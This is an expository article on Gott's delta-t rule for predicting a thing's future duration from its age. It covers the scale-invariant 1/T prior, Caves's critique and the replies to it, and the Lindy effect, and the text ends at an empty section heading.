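# Gott's delta-t rule, the Lindy effect and the scale-invariant prior

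## Gott's rule and the prior that yields it, 1969 to 1994

Gott's rule is a formula for predicting how much longer a thing will last from its present age alone. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published it in *Nature* in 1993. In its best-known form, it gives a 95% chance that a thing's future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott has applied it to Stonehenge, New York plays, governments and the human species, and physicists and philosophers have argued ever since about when, if ever, to rely on it. Much of that argument concerns the prior distribution, a concept from probability theory that Gott did not mention in the 1993 paper.

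Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he got the idea on holiday in the summer of 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall between a degree at Harvard and further study at Princeton. The Wall was eight years old. Gott had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, since he had not come to see the Wall go up or come down. So there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle two quarters of its life. At the start of that period, a quarter of the Wall's life is over and its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, its future is a third as long as its past. He therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell in November 1989, 20 years later.

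One success at even odds is weak evidence for a method, about as good as correctly calling one coin toss, but it was enough to prompt Gott to write up the argument.

### The delta-t argument

Gott calls his reasoning the delta-t argument. It rests on the temporal Copernican principle, the assumption that an observer is not looking at a special time, just as Copernicus denied that the Earth is at a special place. The Wall's present age is t_p, its future duration is t_f, and its total duration is T = t_p + t_f. The 1993 paper, as quoted in Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, defines the Wall's end as its destruction or the disappearance of its last visitor, whichever comes first.

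If the visit falls at random within the lifetime, the fraction t_p/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that it lies below a quarter is a quarter, the chance that it lies below a tenth is a tenth, and for any fraction x

P(t_p ≤ x·T) = x.

Now take any number Y and ask how likely the future is to be at least Y times as long as the past. Since T is t_p + t_f, the condition t_f ≥ Y·t_p amounts to T ≥ (1 + Y)·t_p, or t_p ≤ T/(1 + Y). In other words, the observer must have arrived within the first 1/(1 + Y) of the lifetime. The chance of that is 1/(1 + Y), so

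P(t_f ≥ Y·t_p) = 1/(1 + Y).

This is Gott's rule. For the Wall in 1969, Y = 1 gives an even chance of at least eight more years. Y = 1/3 gives a 3/4 chance of at least 2⅔ more years, and Y = 3 gives a 1/4 chance of at least 24. Subtracting the second chance from the first gives a 50% chance of between 2⅔ and 24 more years, which is the figure Gott quoted to his friend. The rule gives the Wall a chance of 1/3.5, about 29%, of standing for at least 20 more years.

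For publication Gott moved to the 95% that scientists more often ask for, which leaves 2.5%, or one fortieth, at each end. The chance that the future is at least 1/39 of the past is 39/40, and the chance that it is at least 39 times the past is 1/40. Subtracting gives

P(t_p/39 < t_f < 39·t_p) = 38/40 = 95%.

For the Wall this interval runs from about two and a half months to 312 years. Gott also saw Stonehenge in 1969, when it was about 3,868 years old, and the same calculation gives it between 99 and about 151,000 more years. The ranges are this wide because they are based on so little information. Under the rule, the median future duration equals the present age, but the mean is infinite because the chance of a very long future shrinks so slowly as Y grows.

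### Buch's objection

The derivation takes an easily missed step from a statement about the Wall's present age, given its total duration, to a statement about its total duration, given its present age of eight years. The first statement is that a random visitor had one chance in four of coming in the first quarter of the Wall's life, however long it was going to stand. That would still have been true if a treaty had fixed the Wall's life at exactly thirty years. But a visitor who knew both the treaty and the Wall's age would have known that 22 years remained, and would have had no use for Gott's interval.

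In 1994 *Nature* printed responses to Gott from Buch, Goodman and Mackay, and Buch's letter addressed this step. The physicist Carlton Caves (2000) restates the point in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Nobody at the Wall knows T, so a forecaster has to start with a probability distribution for it, called the prior, and then update it on learning the present age to get the posterior.

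Updating by Bayes's theorem means multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood (the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, illustrates this with two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball and gets number 7. The likelihood of a 7 is 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large one, so odds that began even become 100 to 1 in favour of the small urn. This result depends on the prior odds. If there had been a hundred large urns for every small one, drawing a 7 would have made the two kinds equally likely.

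A lifetime works the same way, with total duration in place of the number of balls and present age in place of the number drawn. Because time is continuous, the calculation uses probability densities, curves whose area over a range gives the probability of that range. If the total duration is T years and the observer arrives at a random time within it, the probability is spread evenly over those years, so the density at any present age t_p up to T is 1/T. This is the likelihood of T. If T is less than t_p, the likelihood is zero, since a wall that has stood for eight years cannot have a total duration of six.

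The forecast also depends on the prior. Suppose a visitor in 1969 had thought every total duration for the Wall up to 100 years equally likely. With the same likelihood, the chance that the Wall would at least double its age would then be about 73%, compared with 50% under Gott's rule.

Buch worked out which prior does return Gott's rule: a density proportional to 1/T. He took this as a mark against the rule, for a reason that comes up below. Gott replied in *Nature* that 1/T was the right prior to use when one knows nothing about how long a thing will last. As Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, notes, Gott thus took over his Bayesian derivation from a critic. (Caves thinks that the derivation is itself mistaken, which Gott's defenders dispute.)

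### From the 1/T prior to Gott's rule

The calculation is short. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

1/T × 1/T = 1/T², for T ≥ t_p.

The area under 1/T² from t_p to infinity is 1/t_p. Dividing by that area makes the total probability 1, and the posterior is

p(T | t_p) = t_p/T², for T ≥ t_p.

The future is at least Y times the past when T is at least (1 + Y)·t_p, and the posterior area beyond that point is

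t_p / [(1 + Y)·t_p] = 1/(1 + Y).

The 1/T prior reproduces Gott's rule exactly. For the Wall, the posterior is 8/T². The probability of a total duration beyond 10⅔ years is 8 divided by 10⅔, or 3/4, and the probability of one beyond 32 years is 8/32, or 1/4, so half the probability lies between those two durations. Conversely, anyone who uses the rule at every age with this likelihood is implicitly using the 1/T prior, because the rule requires a posterior that falls as 1/T² and the likelihood supplies only one factor of 1/T.

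Long before the dispute, the statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended this prior for positive quantities with no upper limit. In 1939 he applied it to a traveller who changes trains in a strange town, sees a tram numbered 100 and wants to estimate how many trams the town has, assuming they are numbered from 1. With a prior of 1/n for the number of trams and a likelihood of 1/n for seeing this one, the chance of at least N trams is 100/N, which gives 50% for 200 or more and 10% for 1,000 or more. Gott points out that his reasoning gives the same answers, since the traveller has an even chance of seeing a tram from the first half of the numbers.

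### Why 1/T is called scale-invariant

Agreement with Jeffreys does not show that the prior is a good one. In his 1994 reply, Gott called it "the appropriate vague Bayesian prior", and he later argued that any intelligent observer could adopt it and get results in line with the Copernican principle. The philosophers Monton and Kierland objected in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006) that this argument is circular if the prior is meant to give the delta-t argument independent support. They found a better case for the prior in the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

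*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) starts from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Jaynes imagines two observers whose watches run at different rates, both studying a process whose time scale is completely unknown. If changing the unit of time changed the problem for either observer, that observer must have known something about the scale. So both must use the same function for the prior, each in their own units.

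Jaynes works this through for the rate of a random process, and durations follow the same pattern. Let p(T) be the prior density with T in years, and let a second observer use a unit that makes every number α times larger (α is 12 for months). A duration of T becomes αT, and because the same probability now covers a stretch α times as long, the density there is p(T)/α. If the second observer's function must also be p, then

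p(αT) = p(T)/α for every α.

Setting T to 1 shows that p(α) is a constant divided by α, which is the 1/T prior. This prior gives every order of magnitude equal weight. The area under 1/T is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, whether the range is 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. A flat prior would give each range ten times the weight of the one before.

The argument works only if the two observers' functions agree exactly. If they could differ by a constant factor, any power of T would pass the test, including 1/T². But constant factors drop out of Bayes's theorem when the prior has no finite total, as here. Jaynes's requirement therefore makes 1/T a natural choice, but it is less of a proof than it first appears.

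### A prior that does not add up to 1

The 1/T prior is not normalisable, meaning that its probabilities cannot be made to sum to 1 by dividing them by a constant. Each factor of ten in duration adds the same 2.3 to the total, and there are infinitely many such factors, both towards zero and towards infinity, so the total is infinite. Buch concluded from this that Gott's rule was unreasonable.

Gott answered that the forecast comes from the posterior, which does add up to 1. Observing the present age rules out every duration below t_p, and the extra 1/T from the likelihood makes the probabilities of long durations fall fast enough to have a finite sum. Caves, the rule's most persistent critic, thinks Gott was right about this. Monton and Kierland agree, and add that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi built a system of probability that allows these priors. They also cite Howson and Urbach as philosophers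 who still reject such priors.

Jaynes took the infinite total as a sign that complete ignorance is an idealisation. Nobody with a practical question is indifferent between the scale of an atom and the scale of a galaxy, so a realistic prior keeps the 1/T form over a wide but finite range. If the prior for the Wall stops at 10,000 years, and also has some lower cut-off below eight years, its total is finite and the chance that the Wall doubles its age falls only from 50% to 49.96%. If the prior stops at 100 years, the chance is still about 46%, though the upper end of the original 95% interval lies beyond the cut-off. Buch's complaint therefore has little practical force, at least for the middle of the forecast. It matters far more whether the forecaster is really ignorant of the scale. Gott has said that he uses the 1/T prior because he does not know a problem's scale, not because he thinks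 it has none.

### Where Gott would not use the rule

The rule should therefore not apply when the scale is known. Buch had pointed to exponential decay, the behaviour of a radioactive atom. An atom with a half-life of one hour has an even chance of surviving the next hour whether it is a minute old or a year old, so its age does not affect how much longer it is likely to last. In 1994 Gott agreed that his method does not apply when the decay rate is known, but he kept it for decays of unknown rate. If the average lifetime τ has a prior proportional to 1/τ, averaging the exponential distributions over all values of τ again gives a prior for total duration T proportional to 1/T.

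Other limits concern when the observation is made. A wedding guest should not apply the rule to the marriage, because guests come to see it begin. Nobody can apply it to the universe either, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and could not have observed the universe at a random time in its history. Gott invited readers of *New Scientist* to forecast their own current relationships, reasoning that a magazine's arrival is unrelated to how far along a relationship is. Monton and Kierland object that people know a good deal about how long marriages last, and that this knowledge rules out the 1/T prior even when the timing is random.

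Gott is less dismissive of prior information than some of his examples suggest. He told Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, that the formula is most useful where prior information is weak, as with the lifespan of intelligent species. Where records exist, he expects them to give better predictions. When his *Nature* paper appeared, on 27 May 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the lengths of the 41 earlier presidencies narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the historical chances of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left after 2,795 more days, which is inside all three ranges. Gott compares the rule to a coarse telescope, whose results a sharper instrument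 can refine without proving them wrong.

He also applied the rule to himself. He was 46.3 years old on the day of publication, so the rule gave him a 95% chance of living between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. He granted that mortality statistics would give a better prediction, but he defended the exercise by calculating from population tables that the 95% interval would hold for 96% of everyone alive that day, with most of the failures among the very young and the very old. This calculation tests only the two ends of the interval, not the probabilities the formula assigns within it, such as the one-in-three chance it gave Gott of living past 138.

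## Caves's critique and the defenders' replies, 2000 to 2008

By 1994 Gott had two derivations of his rule, the delta-t argument and the Bayesian calculation with the 1/T prior. Caves thinks both are flawed. He took up the subject in 1999, after *The New Yorker* ran "How to Predict Everything", an article on Gott. He published his critique in 2000 and a simpler version in 2008.

Caves argues that Gott's rule is correct for every possible distribution of lifespans while an observer does not know how old a thing is, but that it cannot then be used to predict anything. Once the observer knows the age, he argues, the only thing to do is rule out lifespans shorter than that age and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

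### When the age is unknown

We can check the first claim with a toy case. A kind of thing comes in two versions, one lasting exactly 10 years and the other exactly 100, and one of each begins every year. Caves writes w(T) for the birth distribution, which is the distribution of total duration among all things of the kind that ever begin. In this case, the two lifespans are equally common in w(T).

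At any one moment, 10 short-lived things and 100 long-lived ones are in progress. Five of the short-lived and 50 of the long-lived are in the first half of their lives, so 55 of the 110 will at least double their age, which matches the 50% given by Gott's rule. The numbers 10 and 100 do not matter, because half of the things with any given lifespan are always in the first half of it. The same goes for every other fraction, so the chance that the future is at least Y times the past is 1/(1 + Y) whatever the birth distribution.

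But the 50% is an average over ages. Everything under 5 years old will double its age. Between 5 and 10, only the long-lived half will. Between 10 and 50 everything will, and above 50 nothing will. Anyone who learns the age should use the figure for that age instead of the overall 50%.

Caves applies this to the Berlin Wall. If Gott had not known when the Wall went up, he would have been right to think he had an even chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life, but he could not have turned that into a number of years. He did know, and in Caves's view the moment eight years after construction is a special time. In general, if S is the survival function (the probability that a thing lasts beyond a given age), the forecast for a thing of age t_p is

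P(t_f ≥ Y·t_p | t_p) = S((1 + Y)·t_p) / S(t_p).

This is the proportion of things reaching the present age that go on to reach 1 + Y times that age. The temporal Copernican principle does not appear in it.

### The missing factor of T

Suppose an observer finds one of the things in the toy case and learns that it is 5 years old. The 1994 method starts from even odds, since the two lifespans are equally common at birth, and multiplies them by the likelihoods, 1/10 and 1/100. This gives the short lifespan a probability of 10/11. But the right probability, found by counting, is 1/2, because one thing with each lifespan began five years ago and both still exist.

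The method goes wrong by using the birth distribution as the prior for a thing already in progress. Long-lived things spend more time in progress, so an observer is more likely to come across them. The in-progress distribution, meaning the distribution of total duration among things still going at a random time, is therefore proportional to T times w(T). In the toy case it starts the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of the long lifespan. The likelihoods then favour the short one by 10 to 1, which makes the odds even again. The same cancellation happens for any birth distribution:

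T·w(T) × 1/T = w(T), for T ≥ t_p.

What remains is the birth distribution without the durations that are too short, as in Caves's second claim.

The physicist Ken Olum made the same objection a few months later in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). He calls the extra T the "anthropic factor" and traces the point to Buch's 1994 letter. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, says he had raised it in 1997 and that Caves found it independently.

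Radioactive decay and similar processes offer a good test, because the birth distribution is known from physics. In Caves's example, an atom entered an excited state 15 minutes ago, and that state lasts 20 minutes on average. The chance that the atom stays there for at least another hour is e⁻³, about 5%, whatever its age. Gott's rule gives 20%. Gott could answer, as he had answered Buch, that he does not apply the rule when the decay rate is known. That answer is less effective against Olum's version of the test, which replaces the 1/T prior with the correct exponential distribution. The 1994 method then still gives the wrong answer, about 1.5%. Restoring the factor of T brings it back to 5%.

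### The birth distribution that gives Gott's rule

Caves could now work out what a forecaster must believe for the rule to hold at a known age. The survival formula has to give 1/(1 + Y) at every age:

S((1 + Y)·t_p) / S(t_p) = 1/(1 + Y).

So half of the things that reach any age must reach twice that age, and a third must reach three times that age. Only a survival function proportional to 1/T does this. The birth distribution is the rate at which the survival function falls, which gives

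w(T) ∝ 1/T².

For example, if everything of this kind lasts at least a year, one in 10 reaches age 10 and one in 20 reaches age 20, so a 10-year-old thing has an even chance of reaching 20. The hazard rate at age T, the chance per unit of time that something of that age will end, is 1/T, or 10% a year at age 10 and 1% a year at age 100.

Multiplying 1/T² by T gives an in-progress distribution of 1/T. Gott's rule is therefore equivalent to a 1/T prior only if the prior describes the total duration of a thing that the observer has found in progress at a random time, before learning its age. The 1994 calculation is correct if the prior has this meaning, but wrong if the prior describes how long things last from the moment they begin.

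The difference is large. Suppose that 1/T is the birth distribution, up to a cap of 10,000 years. The chance that a 10-year-old thing reaches 20 is then

ln(10,000/20) / ln(10,000/10) = 6.21/6.91 ≈ 0.90.

Suppose 1/T is the distribution of total durations among all things that begin, capped at 10,000 years. Something now 10 years old then has a 0.90 probability of lasting at least another 10 years, and its median total duration is about 316 years, against 20 under Gott's rule. Raising the cap pushes the probability towards 1. If 1/T is instead the distribution among things in progress, the cap makes almost no difference.

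| Where the 1/T form applies | Birth distribution | In-progress distribution | Chance that a 10-year-old thing reaches 20, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things in progress | 1/T² | 1/T | 0.50 |
| Things as they begin | 1/T | the same for every T | 0.90 |

Caves also finds a scale-invariance argument for 1/T², modelled on the one by Jaynes. It applies when someone knows that a thing is in progress but knows of no time scale for its past or future. A change of units then multiplies both t_p and t_f by α, so the density must fall by a factor of α² instead of α. The density for a given past and future depends only on their sum, T, so w(αT) = w(T)/α², a condition that 1/T² satisfies. Caves therefore accepts the rule as the best available forecast for a phenomenon with no identifiable time scale, but says that Gott's two derivations do not establish it for anything else.

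Olum uses the same algebra to explain some of Gott's successes. Among Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990, the most common run lengths were around 50 to 100 days. Beyond that peak, the density falls roughly as 1/T^1.7, which is close to 1/T^2. So for established shows, Gott's two mistakes, an unsuitable prior and a missing factor of T, largely cancel. Because the exponent is 1.7 rather than 2, they don't cancel exactly, and the chance that a show doubles its age is about 62%.

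### The dog bet

Caves wanted to know whether Gott believed his own probabilities. Late in 1999 he emailed his department to ask about pet dogs, and he put a notarised list of 24 dogs in his personnel file. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at 2:1 odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice the age it was on 3 December 1999.

Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so. By this rule, he was equally likely to win $2,000 or lose $1,000 on each dog, an expected gain of $500 a dog and $3,000 in all. (In 2000 Caves mistakenly put the total at $6,000, which he corrected in 2008.) Gott would have lost money overall only if he lost at least five of the six bets, which had a 7 in 64 chance, or 11%, under his rule.

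Gott refused the bet, saying "I don't do bets," according to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He also called the bet biased, because his rule applies to a dog picked at random from the whole list, and he predicted that his 95% intervals would hold for about 95% of the 24 dogs. He complained to Glanz that Caves had selected the six dogs unfairly. When Caves contacted the owners in May and June 2008, all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

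Gott's reason for refusing the bet is correct, but it amounts to Caves's first claim. The rule holds for a dog picked at random, as long as nobody looks up its age. But in each of his published forecasts, Gott knew the age and used it. The bet is weaker evidence against the rule when we really don't know how long something lasts, since everyone knows roughly how long dogs live.

### The geysers and the three replies

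Monton and Kierland defend the rule only where information about lifespans is lacking, and they think Caves is uncharitable in treating it as a universal law. In their example, a visitor to Geyser Intergalactic Park has no idea how long geysers shoot. Signs show that one geyser has been shooting for 10 minutes and another for years. The visitor would not be surprised if the first stopped in the next few minutes, but it would seem an extraordinary coincidence if the second did. Monton and Kierland conclude that the visitor should expect a longer future for the older geyser, and they call this change of expectation a "Gott-like shift".

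The case is convincing, but it does not count against Caves, because ruling out short durations can produce the same shift. In the toy case, a new thing has an average of 55 years left, while one that has reached 11 years must be long-lived and has 89 left. Olum is right that we learn only a minimum for the total lifetime from the past lifetime, but that minimum can be very informative.

Monton and Kierland have three replies about the factor of T. The most important is that nothing in Gott's presentation makes his prior a birth distribution. It could equally express a person's opinion about things that exist now, in which case it would already include the factor of T. They do not think rationality requires either reading. But the visitor is looking at two geysers in progress and, knowing nothing else, would reasonably make the same numerical forecast for both, in minutes for one and in years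 for the other. Monton and Kierland therefore apply Jaynes's scale invariance to things in progress, where a 1/T prior gives Gott's rule.

This reply works and is compatible with Caves's algebra. A person with a 1/T prior for things in progress is committed to a birth distribution of 1/T² if such things begin at a steady rate. Caves acknowledges the equivalence in 2008, although he also lists Monton and Kierland among several writers who, in his opinion, had not understood his argument.

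In their second reply, they question the steady rate. If every thing of the kind existed now, the long-lived ones would not be over-represented, and the factor of T would disappear. Bostrom describes a related exception, in which the observer could have looked only while the thing was in progress, however long it lasted. For instance, suppose someone draws one thing from a complete register of the toy case, then draws a random day from its life and reports that it was 5 years old that day. In that case, the short lifespan does have a probability of 10/11. Monton and Kierland admit that their example and Bostrom's are somewhat far-fetched.

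The third reply is that observers may be more likely to come across a thing at some stages of its life than at others. The likelihood is then not 1/T and no longer cancels the factor of T. This is often realistic, but it does little to defend Gott's rule, which also depends on the 1/T likelihood. Monton and Kierland claim only that age can still be informative in such cases, even where Gott's exact numbers do not follow.

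Monton had earlier criticized the argument with Roush. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) argued that Gott had no right to assume that humanity will not last forever, that some versions of his argument conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument is self-refuting. In January 2005 Monton added a note to the online copy, saying he now found the argument "mostly right" where there is no other information.

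The article with Kierland includes a check that the rule is consistent with updating. At 10 minutes, the rule gives a geyser a 1/2 chance of reaching 20 minutes and a 1/4 chance of reaching 40. A visitor who waits until 20 minutes and updates will therefore give it a 1/2 chance of reaching 40, the same chance the rule gives when applied afresh at 20.

### Sober's demand for data

Caves and his opponents all allow that ignorance of the time scale can justify a particular prior, but the philosopher Elliott Sober does not. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), he argues that whether "now" falls at a random point in a thing's lifetime is an empirical question, so the claim that it does needs evidence.

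Sober derives testable predictions from the rule. If it holds for repressive regimes that have lasted 50 years, one in 40 should fall within the next 1.3 years and one in 40 should last more than another 1,950 years. He bets that far fewer would last that long. He also doubts that one in 40 eight-year-old barriers like the Berlin Wall stands for more than another 312 years. The biologist Leigh Van Valen, whom he cites, found that the chance of extinction for a genus or family does not depend on its age. Sober advises anyone without data to "go out and get some".

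Caves offers little evidence for his argument. He does not count any regimes or barriers, and he concedes that Van Valen's data concern genera and families, whereas Gott's forecast is about a species. But he is right that Gott could have looked for records in several of these cases.

Monton and Kierland answer that Gott already gives priority to data, and that people sometimes need a forecast before they can get any. Returning to the park, they argue that on Sober's view a visitor with no data on geysers should be no more surprised to see the old geyser stop than the young one. They imagine Sober replying that, for all the visitor knows, most geysers last slightly longer than the old one has so far. They do not call this irrational, but they think the visitor is more likely to be in one of the many situations where the old geyser's end would be a surprise. Their support for this is an intuition,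 which is unlikely to persuade Sober. The intuition may come from experience, since people have learned that whatever has kept something going for years often lasts. Monton and Kierland grant that this explanation may have some merit, but they keep it separate from Gott's argument.

### What counts as knowing a time scale

Caves agrees with Monton and Kierland on the algebra and on the condition for using the rule, which is that the forecaster knows of no relevant time scale. They disagree about how often forecasters meet that condition.

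Caves thinks it is rare to know of no relevant time scale, at least in human affairs. Institutions depend on people, who retire after a few decades and die after several, and monuments erode. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and the rule gave it an even chance of publishing for at least another 123 years. Caves gets 13% if the hazard rate is a constant 1 in 60 a year, which corresponds to a time scale of roughly one human lifetime. He gets 31% if the hazard rate falls with age but the 60-year scale still matters. The estimates differ this much even though both use the same time scale. Caves does not insist on these models, and he admits that it is often hard to turn a known time scale into a prior.

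Monton and Kierland concede that people often, perhaps always, know more than a thing's age, and that the finite life of the Sun arguably limits any process on Earth. They call Jaynes's argument for the 1/T prior "a beautiful result" but say it does not typically apply in practice. They expect forecasts to be close to Gott's only when there is little information about lifespans.

Olum suggests testing whether someone really knows no time scale by asking what they would have predicted on the day the thing began. Someone who uses 1/T as the birth distribution, with the enormous upper limit that Gott once proposed, would have had to give the Berlin Wall in 1961 about a one in a million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years. Under the 1/T² distribution, with a shortest possible duration of one day, the new wall would have had only a one in 365 chance of standing for a year. Hardly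 anyone in 1961 would have accepted either figure, so people did know something about the time scale. The visitor to the geyser park might have no answer to Olum's question, and so might really know no time scale.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007) raises a different objection in *Against the Copernicans*, that a person cannot be equally ignorant about everything at once. Suppose that play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for 10. The rule gives B an even chance of running for another 10 weeks. The two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule gives their joint run an even chance of lasting another 10. But if B's survival and the survival of both plays are equally probable, then A is certain to still be running then if B is, which Weatherson rightly calls absurd.

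Some readers replied on his blog that the rule should apply to each play separately rather than to the combination. If the plays are independent, the chance that both last another 10 weeks is 1/2 × 100/110, or about 45%. The joint run also has a known time scale, because A had already been running for 90 weeks when the joint run began. Weatherson objected that if knowing the definition of an event counts as special information, the rule is useless. His objection goes too far, since defining a single play's run does not involve a second starting date. But the example shows that a forecaster has to decide which events to treat as basic before claiming to know nothing about their time scales, and that decision requires some knowledge of what keeps the events going.

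## The Lindy effect and what produces it, 1964 to 2026

According to Gott's rule, the older of two things probably has the longer future. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Other writers have noticed this pattern, which they call the Lindy effect, without any argument about the moment of observation. Their work is relevant to the dispute with Caves because it gives concrete reasons why a birth distribution might have the 1/T² form that the rule requires.

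### From comedians to books

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to talk about show business. In 1964 the critic Albert Goldman described one of their beliefs in *The New Republic*. They thought a comedian had a limited stock of material, so one who appeared on television every week would probably be finished after a season, while one who stuck to guest appearances might last into old age. This is nearly the opposite of what the name now means, because more past exposure implies a shorter remaining career.

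The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reversed the idea in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). He wrote that however much a person has published so far, the work will "on the average continue for an equal additional amount". In *Antifragile* (2012), the essayist Nassim Taleb extended this to everything without a natural limit on its lifespan. On his account, a book that has been in print for 40 years will on average stay in print for another 40, and if it survives another decade, it will on average last 50 more years from then. Taleb calls such things non-perishable and treats their survival as a sign of robustness. People are perishable, so their remaining life expectancy falls as they age.

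The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that the effect has no agreed definition. The broad claim is only that future duration grows with age, and Taleb says in a footnote that this is what he means. Narrower versions give a number for future duration. In Mandelbrot's version, the mean future duration equals the present age, while in others the median does.

### Two exponents

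The broad claim holds whenever the hazard rate falls with age, because the mean and median future duration then grow. If the hazard rate is constant, as in radioactive decay, they don't change with age.

The narrow versions require much more. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy’s Law*, found that each of them holds at every age only for a Pareto distribution, whose survival function falls as a fixed power of duration:

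S(T) ∝ 1/T^α.

The exponent α sets how fast long durations become rare. The mean future duration of a thing of age t_p is the area under the survival curve beyond t_p divided by the curve's height at t_p, or t_p/(α − 1). This equals t_p only when α = 2. The median future duration equals t_p when half of the things that reach any age survive to twice that age. The fraction that does so is 1/2^α, so α must be 1.

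No lifetime distribution can make both the mean and the median remaining life equal to current age. If the probability of survival falls as a power law with exponent 2, a book that has been in print for 40 years has a mean remaining life of 40 years but a median of about 17, and a one-in-four chance of lasting another 40. An exponent of 1 raises that chance to one in two but makes the mean infinite.

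An exponent of 1 corresponds to Gott's rule, because it makes the survival function proportional to 1/T, as Caves found the rule requires. Gott does not mention the Lindy effect, and Ord believes his own paper was the first to spell out the mathematical connection.

The choice of exponent can change a forecast enormously. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply the effect to signs of alien technology detectable from Earth. They assume these signals last between one year and a billion years. If signals start at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts, which is the same factor of T that Gott's 1994 calculation left out. Under the mean version of the effect, a detected signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years in total. Under the median version, their formula raises that limit to about 350 million years.

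Ord advises caution with exponent 1 for a similar reason. The infinite mean it gives comes entirely from durations far longer than any on record, and some new cause could prevent such long durations. The median is less sensitive to this, although the Lindy effect may still hold only over a limited range of ages.

### A constant but unknown hazard rate

Ord's main result is that things can show the Lindy effect without becoming safer with age, although the falling hazard rate of a Pareto distribution seems to require it. It is enough that the hazard rate is unknown, or that it varies from one thing to another.

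Ord starts from a problem that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved in the early nineteenth century. Someone draws balls from an urn, putting each one back, and has no idea what share of them are black. If every share was equally likely at the start, then after n white balls in a row the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. The chance that the run continues for at least m more draws is

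(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After nine white balls in a row, the chance that the next ten are also white is 10/20. The run therefore has an even chance of roughly doubling, as under Gott's rule, although the contents of the urn never change.

The same thing happens in continuous time. Suppose that a thing has a constant hazard rate k, and that every value of k between 0 and some maximum K is equally likely. For a given k, the chance of lasting beyond time t is e^(−kt). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives

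S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

Let K be 0.1 a year. A new thing then has about a 20% chance of lasting 50 years. Once it has reached 50, its chance of lasting another 50 is

S(100)/S(50) = 0.1000/0.1987 ≈ 50.3%.

The improvement comes from its survival, which is evidence of a low hazard rate. It would have had less than a 1% chance of reaching 50 with a hazard rate of 10% a year, but a 61% chance with a rate of 1% a year. The estimated hazard rate therefore falls from 5% a year for a new thing to 1.9% at age 50, although the true rate doesn't change.

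When t is large compared with 1/K, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). The birth distribution then falls as 1/T², so in this case a forecaster could reasonably hold the distribution that Caves says the rule needs, even while knowing a time scale (1/K, which is ten years). The rule does badly at ages close to that scale. A 10-year-old thing has a 68% chance of doubling its age, while the rule predicts 50%.

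The result depends on treating all hazard rates up to K as equally likely. Gott also considered decays of unknown rate in 1994, but he gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of the average lifetime, which leads to 1/T instead. Not knowing the hazard rate isn't enough to justify choosing one weighting over the other. The result also requires that the hazard rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is sure that it is at least 1% a year, the 50-year-old thing's chance of lasting another 50 years drops to 31%, and a 500-year-old thing has only about a 0.3% chance of doubling its age.

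However, Ord shows that the Lindy effect can hold even when the hazard rate rises with age, as long as it rises as a power of age and the forecaster is unsure how high it is. If the rate rises in direct proportion to age, the survival function eventually falls as 1/T², a power law with exponent 2, so something that is steadily wearing out can satisfy Mandelbrot's version of the effect. The effect disappears only when the hazard rate grows exponentially or faster.

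### Learning that a thing is robust

Taleb explains the effect by arguing that some things gain strength from the shocks they survive, so they age in reverse. An institution, for example, might do this by learning from each crisis. But in Ord's model the thing itself stays the same, and the observer learns that it was robust all along.

A population can produce the effect in the same way. If some buildings are badly made and others well made, the bad ones fall down early and the old buildings that remain are mostly good, even though no building has become stronger. Taleb allows for this too, remarking that the technologies prone to ageing are already dead.

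In 2021 Taleb proposed another mechanism, in which robustness follows a random walk. Everything starts with the same robustness, which then drifts up or down with equal probability, and a thing ends when its robustness falls below a fixed threshold. Lifetimes then follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1/2, so the median future duration is three times the present age. Old things tend to be more robust than new ones in this model because most of those whose robustness drifted down have already ended, not because ageing makes them more robust.

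We cannot tell these explanations apart from lifespans alone, since several of them lead to the same survival curve. Ord suggests inspecting individual things to find their hazard rates, or running the same thing many times. Anyone trying to make something last longer needs to know which explanation is correct, though a forecaster may not. If old firms survive because weak ones failed early, for instance, getting older would not make a firm more durable.

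Ord also distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in recorded lifespans, from an epistemic one, which appears in a person's estimates. Records can show that a kind of thing lacks the empirical effect, but they cannot refute the epistemic effect in the same way, because it depends on what the person knew beforehand. Anyone who knows the true distribution of lifespans will see either both effects or neither.

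### Gott's tests on plays and leaders

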